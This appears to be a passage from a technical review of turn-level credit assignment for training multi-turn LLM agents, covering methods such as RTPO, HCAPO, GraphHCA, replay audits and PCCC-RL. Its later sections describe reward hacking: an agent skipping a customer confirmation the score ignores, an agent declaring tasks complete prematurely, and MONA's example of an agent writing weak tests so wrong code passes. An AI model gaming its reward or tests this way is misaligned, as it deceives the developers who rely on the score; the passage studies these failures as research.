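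To explain why this helps, they split an episode's advantage into three parts:

R − E[R] = [R − Q(s, a)] + [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s) − E[R]]

The outcome reward after an action depends on how good the agent's position already was, the action's true advantage, and luck after the turn. If all continuations start from the same state, the position's value is the same for each and cancels out of the comparison. When the states differ, it only adds noise, like GRPO's baseline error at later turns, although Li, Cao and colleagues call it a bias. Luck after the turn remains even from the same state, so with few continuations an action can still score highest by chance.

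Branching rules out false matches, provided the saved state includes everything that affects the rest of the episode. For the keyboard exchange, that means the database and the simulated customer's side of the conversation. A saved state can also help check the credit that other methods assign, as a later section describes. But branching requires the agent to generate many more turns. A ten-turn episode with seven continuations per turn takes about 395 turns if every continuation runs to the tenth turn, compared with 80 for eight ordinary episodes.

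With an 8-billion-parameter model, RTPO averaged 61.7 on eight math and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for GRPO. Much of this difference may come from a mismatch in GRPO's prompts rather than from credit assignment. The GRPO run generated its episodes from shortened histories but trained on full ones, while RTPO trains on exactly the prompts the agent saw.

To isolate the effect of credit, the researchers gave every method the full history and tested the agents on four math benchmarks. RTPO averaged 79.1 percent, compared with 78.2 for ARPO, the best of three other methods with turn- or tree-level credit. RTPO beat ARPO on three benchmarks but scored 66.7 percent on AIME24 to ARPO's 73.3, a difference of two answers on a 30-problem test.

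## Concentrating credit on turns that show progress

Branching from a saved state takes many extra turns, so developers have looked for quicker ways to tell which turns mattered. In the simulated shop, a program can compare the database with the correct one after every turn and give the credit to the turns that brought it closer. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule in *Coverage, Not Targeting* and found that it worked worse than giving every turn the same credit. They conclude that how many turns get credit matters more than which ones do. Their experiments show that putting all of an episode's credit on one turn does harm, but they provide weaker evidence that the choice of turns hardly matters.

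### One batch, several kinds of credit

The main experiment used retail tasks from τ²-bench, like the keyboard exchange, in which success depends only on the final database. Qwen3-14B acted as the agent, and an untrained copy of it played the customer.

In each of five runs, the researchers collected one batch of 48 episodes, six attempts at each of eight tasks. They then trained several copies of the agent on that batch, each with a different kind of credit:

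- Binary: an episode scores 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if not, and every turn gets the episode's advantage.
- Uniform: the score is the agent's progress toward the correct database, which can be partial, and every turn gets the full advantage.
- Progress turns: the score is the same as for uniform credit, but the turns that made the progress divide the advantage among themselves.
- Random turns: the shares are the same as for progress turns, but they go to randomly chosen turns.

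For progress turns, the credit of turn t in episode i is

aₜ = Aᵢ · Δₜ / Σⱼ Δⱼ

where Aᵢ is the episode's advantage and Δₜ is the progress made in turn t, or zero if the database moved away from its goal. Suppose an episode has ten turns, an advantage of +1 and a single write that makes all the progress. Uniform credit gives +1 to all ten turns, while progress credit gives +1 to the write and nothing to the other nine. The write gets the same credit either way, so the two rules differ only in what they give the lookups and messages.

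Each copy got a single update, with two passes through the batch. With more updates, the copies would have collected different episodes, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of the credit from the effect of the data. However, a single update does not show what happens over a full training run.

The main test score is the share of required changes to existing database entries that the agent made correctly on 19 new tasks, with four attempts at each. Unwanted changes don't lower this score, so an agent that exchanges the keyboard correctly but also cancels another order still gets full marks. The official success rate, measured over 20 tasks, is stricter.

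| Credit | Required changes made | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.522 | 0.367 |
| Binary | 0.484 | 0.351 |
| Uniform | 0.563 | 0.403 |
| Uniform, with scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 only | 0.560 | – |
| Progress turns | 0.510 | 0.340 |
| Random turns (four runs) | 0.513 | – |

### A denser score and a different placement

Uniform credit beat binary credit by 0.079 because it uses partial scores, which can still rank the attempts in a group that fails entirely. Both rules credit every turn equally, so the placement of credit doesn't explain the difference. About 90 percent of the groups had differing scores with partial credit, compared with 65 percent with binary scores. Three score levels worked almost as well as a continuous score, so a rough ranking of failures seems to be enough.

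Zhou and colleagues call the binary reward harmful because it left the agent performing worse than before training in four of five runs. This result comes from one update on 48 episodes. The *MUA-RL* agent trained for much longer with a reward only for completing the task, and it improved on the retail tasks.

Partial scores also change the objective. Suppose one approach always makes 70 percent of the required changes but never finishes, while another makes all of them 60 percent of the time and none otherwise. Partial scores favor the approach that never finishes.

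Uniform and progress credit differ only in how they distribute credit across turns. Progress credit averaged 0.053 lower on the main score and solved 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks. Its main score was lower in every run, by 0.003 to 0.134. A t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.09, so this experiment alone is only suggestive evidence that progress credit performs worse.

Concentrating credit on random turns did about as badly as concentrating it on progress turns. The average for random turns was 0.014 higher in the four runs that included both, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.10. The interval is so wide that either rule could be better than the other by more than the whole deficit of 0.053. The researchers acknowledge that they found no difference but did not show that the rules are equivalent.

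The tests are noisy. When the researchers tested four of the trained agents a second time, their scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. The researchers therefore compare only agents tested together. This removes any shift that affects all of those agents, but not the random variation in each agent's own conversations.

### One visible turn in a long chain

To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues compare two numbers. One is k, the effective number of turns that show progress. If the turns' shares of the progress are w₁, w₂ and so on, the usual formula is k = 1/Σwₜ², which gives 1 if a single turn made all the progress and 2 if two turns made half each. The other is C, the number of tool calls that success depends on. The ratio

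V_d = k/C

is what they call verifier information density, the share of the necessary chain that the checking program can see.

In 98 percent of the retail episodes, the final write was the only turn that showed progress. A successful episode needed a chain of five to eight calls, so the density is between 0.12 and 0.20. The lookups in the chain don't change the database, but the agent needs them. In a sample of successful episodes, 72 of the 76 different identifiers in the final writes did not appear in the customer's instructions.

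On this account, progress credit and random credit both fail because they reach only one step in the chain, while uniform credit reaches every step. A program that checks only for changes of state cannot detect the lookups, so the researchers expect low densities in most benchmarks for tool-using agents.

They used a simulation to find the density above which targeted credit does better than uniform credit. A small neural network made 12 choices in a row, of which only some mattered, and a correct choice counted only if all earlier ones that mattered were also correct. At five densities from 0 to 1, targeted credit differed from uniform credit by −0.43, −0.36, −0.27, −0.11 and +0.36. The crossover was at a density of about 0.81 and stayed between 0.75 and 0.91 for chains of 4 to 10 choices.

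This threshold may not carry over to language models. In the simulation, each visible choice was scored right or wrong separately, so a higher density gave the targeted rule more information. In the shop, progress credit only divides a single advantage. The simulated network also started untrained, while Qwen3-14B already completed the necessary lookups in about 70 percent of episodes. When the researchers raised the density for a smaller Qwen3 model by giving the credit rule information about which lookups were correct, targeted credit still did no better than uniform credit.

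The account also doesn't explain why progress credit left the agent slightly worse than before training, since getting no credit doesn't make a lookup less likely. Part of the reason may be how the rule treats partly successful episodes. Suppose four of six attempts at a task score 1 and two score 0.5 because the agent forgot the second item. The two weaker attempts each have an advantage of −1.41, and progress credit puts all of it on the write that got the first item right and none on the step where the agent lost track of the second. Uniform credit penalizes both steps.

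Credit for progress often goes to the wrong turn when an attempt falls short. Even if crediting random turns works just as well as this rule, a rule that finds the actual mistakes might do better than both.

### Another benchmark and another model family

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the multi-turn part of BFCL V3, a function-calling benchmark in which a program checks the state of the system after each user request. The program detects about two calls in a chain of five or six, a density of about 0.4. With Qwen3-8B and eight runs, crediting only the visible steps lowered success by 0.036 compared with uniform credit, and crediting random turns lowered it by 0.034. The interval for the difference between these two rules stays within ±0.031, which is much narrower than in the shop. Crediting visible steps could still have an advantage over crediting random turns that is nearly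 as large as the loss relative to uniform credit.

The strongest evidence comes from ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-using model from the Llama family. Over 32 runs on BFCL, crediting only the visible steps lowered success by 0.048 and did worse than uniform credit in 29 runs. The researchers could not repeat the shop experiment outside the Qwen family because the other open models they tried rarely succeeded at it. With the small Qwen3-4B, which finished the necessary lookups in only 24 percent of episodes, the kind of credit made no difference. They say their account predicts this result, but almost any account would predict it for a model that rarely succeeds.

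### Giving every rule the same total

Uniform credit has a benefit unrelated to where it places credit. In an episode with n turns, it assigns a total of n times the advantage, while the other rules divide a single advantage among the turns. The larger total could simply produce a larger update.

This objection largely doesn't apply in the shop. Gradient clipping scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a limit, and every logged update reached that limit, so all were the same size. The agents trained with uniform and progress credit also ended up about equally far from the original model.

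For ToolACE, the researchers tested the objection directly. In 20 runs, they compared several rules that divide the same total:

| Turns that share the advantage | Compared with undivided uniform credit | Compared with equal division among all turns |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the most visible progress | −0.081 | −0.048 |
| Visible steps (about 3) | −0.050 | −0.017 |
| Random turns (about 3) | −0.036 | −0.003 |
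| All tool calls (5 or 6) | −0.023 | +0.010 |
| All turns | −0.033 | 0 |

When the totals are equal, only crediting a single turn is clearly worse. The deficit for visible steps shrinks by two thirds, and the remaining 0.017 isn't statistically reliable. Crediting three random turns worked practically as well as crediting all of them. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that results improve steadily as credit covers more of the chain, but this pattern appears only if one leaves out the random turns.

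Dividing the advantage among all turns by itself produces a deficit of 0.033. The researchers attribute this to the smaller total advantage, and doubling the learning rate for visible steps did cut their deficit from 0.050 to 0.024. But dividing by the number of turns also gives each turn less weight in a long episode than in a short one, and the sweep doesn't separate the two causes.

### What random turns get on average

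The result for random turns makes sense because a rule that assigns an episode's shares to its n turns at random gives each turn an average credit of Aᵢ/n, the same as equal division. Apart from the effects of clipping, random credit therefore has the same expected update as equal division and only adds noise. If one random turn out of ten gets all the credit, the noise is √10 (about three) times as large relative to the signal. If three of the ten share the credit, it is less than twice as large.

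This also changes the coverage account. A random turn covers only one link of the chain per episode, but over a batch of 48 episodes random credit reaches the lookups too. Progress credit never reaches them, and more data wouldn't change that, whereas it would average out the noise from random turns. The two rules could therefore score about the same after one update but differ over a full training run, which this design can't detect.

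The harm from progress credit also depends on applying the rule to advantages. If the agent is instead rewarded for progress, lookups keep their credit. Zhou and colleagues tested this on BFCL with Qwen3-8B, weighting each turn by the progress still to come. Over five runs, it scored highest of the eight rules they compared. It scored 0.045 above crediting only the visible steps, although the confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.003 to 0.087.

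Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, used such rewards over full training runs. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where several automatic checks decide whether a task is complete. The method reruns the checks after every turn. If R is the outcome reward, T the last turn and Φₜ the share of checks that pass after turn t, the reward-to-go is

Gₜ = R + 0.5 · (Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁)

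In one example, the user wants to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. The agent reads the list of alarms, moves the wake-up alarm, switches off one of the others, and declares the task complete with the other still on. These four turns get credit of 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0 before the method subtracts an average. Reading the list gets as much credit as moving the alarm, although reading passes no check.

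The method adds this turn-level credit to an advantage for the whole episode. Compared with applying the same total score only to whole episodes, this raised the task completion rate by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points for three model sizes, averaged over three runs each. The denser score alone did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO, unlike in the single-update experiment.

Placement can therefore help, but here it acts as a baseline, because Φₜ₋₁ is fixed before the agent acts in turn t. The comparison doesn't fully isolate placement, because the turn-level part isn't divided by the standard deviation, which also changes how much each task counts. Ma and colleagues note that every turn in an episode gets the same turn-level credit if all the checks pass on the last turn. This is usual in the retail shop, where their method would fall back on equal credit. Equal credit has its own problems,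 such as penalizing useful tool calls in failed episodes, as in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*.

### Stopping too early, or never finishing

If credit goes to the turn that ends the task, an agent may learn to end it too soon. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports this in an agent that clicked through simulated phone screens to reach a target page, using two kinds of action, "click" and "complete." Early in training, its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly, because it had learned to choose "complete" prematurely or too often. The researchers attribute this to reward being concentrated on the final turn and to the rule that a task normally ends with "complete."

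Their explanation is plausible. If only the last turn gets credit, "complete" gets all the credit for a success and the clicks that led to it get none. But the study describes its multi-turn reward as 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise, so an agent could gain from stopping on the wrong page only if that reward had a loophole. The study's separate reward for single steps does have one. "Complete" automatically earns the point for clicking in the right place, and the agent earns another point by stating that it has reached the target page.

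The researchers stopped the behavior by training mostly on clicks, without changing how they assigned credit. The reward then rose gradually, and outputs stayed the same length. They did not compare different placements of the same reward, so the case shows that premature completion happens but not that final-turn credit caused it.

Step scores can also push an agent the other way. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a model that answers yes-or-no questions to score whether each step had made progress, and added the scores to GRPO's advantage. In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high, and the agent learned to browse more and buy less. They corrected this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

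They also tested a simple rule in ALFWorld that gave a reward of 1 to any valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. The agent soon spent more of its time looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects. After 60 rounds of training, it solved 11.4 percent of tasks, compared with 37.1 percent for GRPO alone and 72.1 percent with the model's answers, in one run each. Unlike progress credit in the shop, this rule adds a reward instead of dividing an existing one, so it changes which behavior is best.

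### A control for claims about the right steps

Zhou and colleagues recommend their random-turn comparison as a test for any method that claims to find the steps that matter. One copy of the agent trains with the method's credit, and another trains on the same episodes with the same credit values assigned to random turns within each episode. If both copies do equally well, finding the right steps can't explain the method's gain over ordinary GRPO. The gain may instead come from more total credit or from a different score.

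Shuffling adds noise, so a method could pass the test just by being less noisy than its shuffled version. A fair test also needs a version that spreads the same total evenly. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both comparisons. Its method mixes GRPO's episode advantage with GiGPO's step advantage, giving the step advantage more weight when the model's response was more surprising. The method solved 96.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.4 percent using a constant weight close to the method's average and 88.5 percent when the mixing weights were shuffled within each episode.

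Placement therefore seems to have added about 4.5 points rather than 8.3, though each version appears to have been trained only once. All three versions gave every turn some credit, so the result doesn't contradict the harm seen when one turn gets all of it. The result also doesn't show that the method found the decisive steps. The agent's actions varied more at steps with higher weights, but a separate test found no clear sign that the choice of action affected the outcome more at those steps.

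Some studies check how credit is distributed rather than how it affects training. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses the environment's response to an action to divide credit among the action's tokens. When the researchers substituted responses from unrelated episodes, the largest share for any token fell from 0.38 to 0.21 on average. The division clearly depends on the right feedback, but an agent might learn just as well without it. *My FAULT* (2026) asks a language model to mark the decisive error in each of 300 failed episodes and measures how close the most heavily penalized step is to that error. The language model may be wrong about which error was decisive, and testing this requires changing the step and replaying the rest of the episode.

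## Checking step credit by replaying the episode

Replaying an episode from a changed step shows directly whether the step mattered. Hindsight credit is a substitute that takes less compute. It compares how likely an action was when the agent chose it with how likely it is given the outcome.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, made this precise. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let h(a | s, success) be that action's share of the successful episodes that pass through s. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, Bayes' rule gives

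h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

The ratio is 1 if the action makes no difference and above 1 if it helps. Suppose the exchange agent checks the stock first in half of its episodes and writes immediately in the other half. It succeeds 80 percent of the time when it checks first and 60 percent when it doesn't. Out of 100 episodes, 70 succeed, and 40 of those include the check. The check appears in 57 percent of successes and 50 percent of all episodes, so its ratio is 1.14, which equals the success rate with the check divided by the overall success rate (0.8/0.7).

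One version of the method uses the credit R · (1 − π/h), where R is the return. After a success, the check gets 1 − 0.7/0.8 = +0.125 and writing at once gets 1 − 0.7/0.6 = −0.17. After a failure, both get zero. Averaged over successes and failures, the credits are +0.1 and −0.1, which are the true advantages, so the expected update is correct. Luck after the action hardly affects the credits, and the variance of a single update is about 0.001, compared with 0.05 for a perfect critic.

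But these numbers require the exact ratio, and anyone who has that ratio already knows how Q compares with V. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the action from the state and the outcome. That prediction is hard when the agent is a language model, because its next action can be almost any text.

### HCAPO: scoring actions in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, let the agent's own model do the estimating. Their method, HCAPO, adds the final state of the episode to the prompt and measures how probable the agent's action then is. It averages over the action's tokens, so that long actions don't score lower just for being long. If pₜ is the resulting score for step t, the step's weight is

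ρₜ = pₜ / (average of p over all steps in the episode), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

HCAPO multiplies the discounted outcome reward by this weight, normalizes the result within the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In successful episodes, it sets negative step terms to zero. The scoring takes only about 8.3 percent of training time because the model processes existing text without generating new text.

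With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached 91.4 percent success on ALFWorld and 73.8 percent on WebShop. These scores are 13.8 and 7.7 points above GRPO's in the GiGPO study, but at most a point above GiGPO's.

However, the weight isn't the hindsight ratio, because HCAPO never measures how likely the action was without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues argue that hindsight probabilities average out to the original probability. That is true of one action in one state, averaged over all possible outcomes, but HCAPO averages over the different actions in a single episode. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that an action can then score highly just because it was plausible from the start.

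Suppose an episode has two steps, a routine lookup and a stock check. The lookup has a probability of 95 percent with or without the outcome in the prompt, while adding the outcome raises the probability of the stock check from 20 to 60 percent. The hindsight ratios are therefore 1 for the lookup and 3 for the check. With HCAPO's settings, the weights are about 1.05 for the lookup and 0.95 for the check, so the check gets the smaller weight even though the outcome made it more likely.

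Chakrabarti and Indurthi's method, RELACE, scores each action with and without the outcome and takes the ratio of the two scores. It then compares the weighted returns only among actions from matching states. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE reached 96.4 percent on ALFWorld and 79.4 percent on WebShop, compared with published results of 87.0 and 68.5 percent for HCAPO. Since RELACE differs from HCAPO in both the score and the comparison, these results don't show how much taking the ratio mattered.

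Some of HCAPO's gains may also come from its discount rather than its hindsight scores. The hindsight weights of two steps can differ by a factor of at most 1.5, and the discount of 0.95 per step produces a difference that large over eight steps. The HCAPO agent finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for the GRPO agent. Tan and colleagues credit the hindsight scores with exposing redundant actions, but the discount also favors short episodes. Their ablation varies the weight of the whole step term, so it can't separate the two effects. In a failed episode, the outcome reward is zero, so multiplying it by a hindsight score gives zero for mistakes and good steps alike.

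### Typical of success

An action can be common in successful episodes without contributing to their success. For example, after the exchange agent records an exchange in the database, it may ask whether the customer needs anything else. Nearly every successful episode contains this question, and a model given a successful ending assigns it a high probability, but the database is already correct by then. The question is just as likely when the outcome isn't given, so the exact ratio of the two probabilities would be 1. A score that uses only the probability given the outcome can still reward the question.

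Dividing by the original probability removes this error but not others. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that, with exact probabilities, the ratio ranks the actions in a state by their chance of success. But when a language model is given the outcome in its prompt, its probabilities reflect only its own expectations of what a successful agent would have done. If it associates success with careful confirmation messages, it will assign those messages a higher probability in hindsight, even when the final check examines only the database.

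Tan and colleagues found the opposite error. In ALFWorld, the model readily gave credit for the final cleaning of an object but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a container, which the cleaning depended on. They partly corrected this by averaging each step's credit with the next step's, which raised the larger model's success rate to 96.9 percent.

### An audit by executed replay

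Executed replay measures a step's effect instead of inferring it. As in RTPO, one branches from the saved state before the step, here with either the original action or an alternative, and lets the same policy finish the episode. After several repetitions of each,

effect of the step = success rate after the original action − average success rate after the alternatives

Heady Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, used such replays to check the credit that other methods assign. (This is not the Zhang who surveyed credit assignment methods.)

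The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model working in ALFWorld. Zhang first collected 50 episodes and, at each step, sampled four alternative actions the agent might have chosen. Zhang then ran at least three continuations from each action. The revised text of October 2026 adds a deeper test of 172 turns, four from each of 43 episodes. This test ran 32 continuations from every original action and every alternative, 27,520 in total, and split each set of 32 into two independent banks of 16.

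If replay measured the effects precisely, the two banks would agree. The Pearson correlation between them, which depends on the size of the effects, was 0.736, but the Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order, was 0.330, below the minimum of 0.5 that Zhang had set in advance for a stable ranking. This is probably because a few turns had large effects that showed up in both banks, while most had effects near zero, whose order is mostly chance. In the second bank, only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

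To test the credit signals, Zhang used the first set of replays, which covers more turns but has only three continuations per action. Step scores from a 72-billion-parameter language model had a weak but statistically reliable correlation with the replay effects, with a median rank correlation of 0.114 within an episode. HCAPO's hindsight credit had a correlation of 0.019, with a 95 percent interval from −0.109 to 0.081. The audit therefore found no reliable relationship between hindsight credit and the replay effects, but it also didn't establish that the language model's scores are better than hindsight credit.

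Zhang's August abstract had gone further, claiming that none of the signals beat chance at identifying the steps that mattered. Under its rule, a signal counted as no better than chance if its confidence interval overlapped with the interval for the same scores in shuffled order. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is real, and the rule used only one shuffle per signal. The revision compares each signal with 10,000 shuffles and finds the weak relationship for the judge.

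The August version had also called 30.5 percent of turns pivotal because their measured effect wasn't exactly zero. But even if every action in a state succeeds half the time, three continuations of each action will show some difference in success rates by chance about nine times out of ten. According to the revision, only 24 of those 1,768 turns had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero.

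Another finding from August is consistent with the missing comparison in HCAPO. The hindsight credit had a median rank correlation of 0.75 with the probability the agent originally gave the action. In one episode, the agent tried four times in a row to take a cloth from a toilet, even though the first attempt had failed. The model assigned the repetitions probabilities above 99.99 percent, because repeated text is easy to predict.

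### Replacing actions in failed episodes

Even if credit ranks steps poorly, it could still help find a place to try something else. Zhang tested this on 30 of the failed episodes, changing the step with the lowest hindsight credit among the four tested in each. Zhang used the first bank of replays to choose the alternative and the second to measure how well it did, so that a lucky result in the first bank couldn't inflate the gain.

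The replacements succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than the original actions, with an adjusted interval from 0.6 to 20.6 points. They also succeeded 3.33 points more often than replacements at randomly chosen steps, but the interval, from −2.1 to 13.3 points, includes zero. So replay can find better actions, but it remains unclear whether using hindsight credit to choose the step helps.

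Choosing the step where the agent had been least confident gave the same average gain as hindsight credit, 8.54 points. The two methods picked the same step in 23 of the 30 episodes, so this result is hardly independent confirmation. It does suggest that a developer could skip computing the hindsight scores.

### What the audit leaves open

Even 16 continuations give only a rough measurement of a turn's effect. The median confidence interval was 0.59 wide, so most effects smaller than about 0.3 would go undetected. An action that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points would matter a great deal in training but could be indistinguishable from zero here.

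The audit also excludes turns where the agent didn't produce four different valid alternatives, which made up 13 percent of turns in the first test. The agent was very confident at most of these turns. Some may be routine, but others may be repeated mistakes that a good credit method should catch.

Restoring the state is another source of error. ALFWorld responded identically every time in Zhang's checks, but a language model may not. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) explains that a model given the same text again produces slightly different probabilities because the hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on how it batches and splits the work. Researchers who replay from text usually assume these differences average out.

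A low correlation doesn't prove that a credit signal would train an agent badly, either. The audit ranks the steps of an episode against one another, but a policy update depends on how actions in the same state compare. Suppose two steps have true advantages of 0.1 and 0.3. Adding 0.5 to the credit of every action at the first step changes the values to 0.6 and 0.3, which reverses their order. The expected update stays the same because the added 0.5 is a baseline that depends only on the state. GRPO gives every step in an episode equal credit, so it can't rank them, but its expected update is still right apart from the effect of normalization.

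This argument alone isn't enough for HCAPO, because HCAPO's weights depend on the action as well as the state. Testing the direction of its update would require scoring several actions from the same state and comparing those scores with replay results.

Training an agent is the more practical test, but Zhang's training runs lasted only six updates. All the agents got slightly worse. They started with 77 to 79 correct answers on 128 tasks and ended with 70 when the scoring model saw the outcome, 72 when it didn't, and 73 when training used only outcome rewards. These differences are well within the noise.

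A longer comparison in the August version had a different problem, because its training code dropped every turn with zero credit. The number of optimizer steps per round therefore ranged from 8 to 112, depending on the credit rule. The trained agents differed in the probabilities they gave to actions, but the amount of training seems to explain this better than the credit values themselves.

### Training on a few replays

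If replay measures credit better, one can train on it directly. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun et al., 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching, reading passages and verifying claims. Its method, PCCC-RL, restores the saved state, runs both the agent's action and an alternative, and subtracts the alternative's final score from that of the agent's action. To limit computation, it replays only some decisions and predicts the credit of the rest.

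If d is the predicted credit, q the probability of replaying the decision and D the difference that a replay finds, the credit is

d without a replay, and d + (D − d)/q with one

Suppose the prediction is 0.1 and the method replays a quarter of such decisions, so q is 0.25. If the original action succeeds and the alternative fails, D is 1 and the credit is 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7. Dividing by q weights each replay to account for the decisions the method skipped, so the average credit is right even when the predictions are wrong. However, the credit is noisy because an occasional correction can be very large.

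The choice of alternative must not depend on the action the agent took. Suppose checking the stock succeeds 80 percent of the time and writing at once succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the method compared checking with a similar check that succeeds 78 percent of the time, but compared writing at once with giving up, which never succeeds, the credits would be +0.02 and +0.60, and training would favor the worse action. If the alternative depends only on the conversation so far, its average score is a valid baseline. Meng and colleagues prove that the expected update then equals the ordinary policy gradient.

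They first tested the accuracy of the credit in a small artificial environment where they could compute every decision's true effect. Replay cut the typical error from 0.116 for the predictions alone to 0.067. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on two question-answering benchmarks, counting an answer as correct only if the agent also cited the complete supporting evidence:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
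|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Same replay access, without the correction | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| C3, another replay method | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The second row is the most informative comparison. That method also replayed decisions on the same schedule, but used the replays only to train a model that scores steps. The gap of about four points suggests that also using the replays to correct the predictions helps. But when Meng and colleagues gave both methods identical data for a single update, PCCC-RL led by only 0.12 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was statistically reliable. The advantage seen in a full run therefore has to build up across many updates, and a test as short as Zhang's could easily miss it.

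Each method in the table could generate 100 million tokens, including any replays. Within that limit, PCCC-RL used about 14 percent more computation than ordinary training on outcomes, and for the same amount of original experience it used about twice as much. Its lead also depended on the budget. On MuSiQue, at the largest amount of computation the methods had in common, C3 and a version that randomly chose which decisions to replay both did better.

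Any errors in the final score also carry over to the step credit that replay assigns. With a fifth of the verifier's labels corrupted, PCCC-RL fell to 30.2 percent on MuSiQue. Replay requires a state that developers can restore, so for live services and irreversible actions they would need an isolated copy or a simulator.

A learned model might replace the restored state. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how an observed episode would have gone with a different action but the same chance events. They use the predicted return as a baseline, so an action gets less credit for good luck in the environment. They found such a model easier to learn than one that predicts whole episodes from scratch, at least where the environment is harder to predict than the effect of an action.

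### Hindsight credit from a graph of states

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid both replays and the model's own hindsight. If an action always leads from state s to the same next state s′, the chance of success after the action is simply the chance of success from s′. The hindsight ratio becomes

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = V(s′) / V(s)

and GraphHCA uses its logarithm, log V(s′) − log V(s), as the step's reward. In the exchange task, where the chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, finding the customer earns log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 and retrieving the order earns 0.34.

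GraphHCA estimates V by merging identical states from a group of eight episodes into one graph. It assigns a value of 1 to the final states of successful episodes and 0 to those of failed ones, then repeatedly sets every other state's value to 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. A failed episode can therefore earn credit for reaching a state from which another episode succeeded. GraphHCA then normalizes the rewards among all actions taken from the same state and adds GRPO's advantage.

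These calculations took 0.062 percent of the running time. With GraphHCA, the small model succeeded on 95.7 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71.1 percent for GRPO and 91.0 percent for GraphGPO, which scores steps by their distance from success on the same kind of graph. On WebShop, GraphHCA and GraphGPO tied at 81.3 percent. When Zhu and colleagues used the best following state instead of averaging over the following states, the ALFWorld result fell to 90.1 percent, so most of the advantage over GraphGPO seems to come from accounting for how often each path succeeded.

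The formula depends on the environment always responding the same way, which is true of ALFWorld but may not be true of a simulated customer. When responses vary, averaging logarithms can favor a question with a steady, mediocre chance of success over one whose chance is higher on average but sometimes close to zero. The leftover confidence reward for search agents has the same problem.

Even in a predictable environment, small groups can give the worse action positive credit on average. Suppose seven of eight episodes take action A from some state and one takes action B, each action leads to its own next state, and all episodes are equally long. Normalization gives B a step credit of +2.65 whenever its single attempt beats A's average, however slightly, and −2.65 whenever it does worse. If A succeeds 70 percent of the time and B 60 percent, B scores above A's average in 55 percent of such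 groups and below it in 40 percent, so B's average step credit is +0.40 although it is the worse action. GRPO's advantage only partly offsets this. Replaying B a few more times from the saved state would reveal the mistake, but GraphHCA was designed to avoid those extra runs.

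## Keeping later rewards from reaching earlier steps

Most of the methods so far are meant to trace the outcome reward back to the steps that earned it. This helps only if the reward measures what the developer wants. The shop's score doesn't depend on whether the agent asked the customer to confirm an exchange. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time if it asks and 85 percent if it doesn't, because asking sometimes uses up the last turn. The best policy under this score is to skip the question. Potential-based shaping and return-equivalent redistribution preserve whatever policy is best under the score, including this one. If they also reduce noise, the agent may learn sooner to skip the question.

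Skipping the question takes one bad decision, but other exploits need several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward hacking" for cases where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want if they understood it. It calls the hacking multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Ordinary training can teach an agent such a plan because the first step's reward-to-go includes whatever the later exploit earns.

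Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) passes no later reward back to an earlier step. Instead, an overseer (a person or another model) rates how useful each step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what the step led to.

### The two objectives

At step i, the two kinds of training look for the action aᵢ that maximizes

ordinary training: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j

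MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. In ordinary training, the agent learns to plan ahead from the rewards that follow, whereas training with MONA can teach planning only through the overseer's forecast. MONA therefore deliberately changes both the best policy and the expected update.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns the share of those tests that it passes. A rater gives thorough tests 0.9 and weak ones 0.7. The agent's code passes 60 percent of the thorough tests, while wrong code can pass all of the weak ones. If the agent writes each kind half the time, the average return is 1.6 and the average score for the tests alone is 0.8. Using these averages as baselines, the first step gets the following credit:

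| Tests | Score for the tests | Later score for the code | Credit with ordinary training | Credit with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1 |
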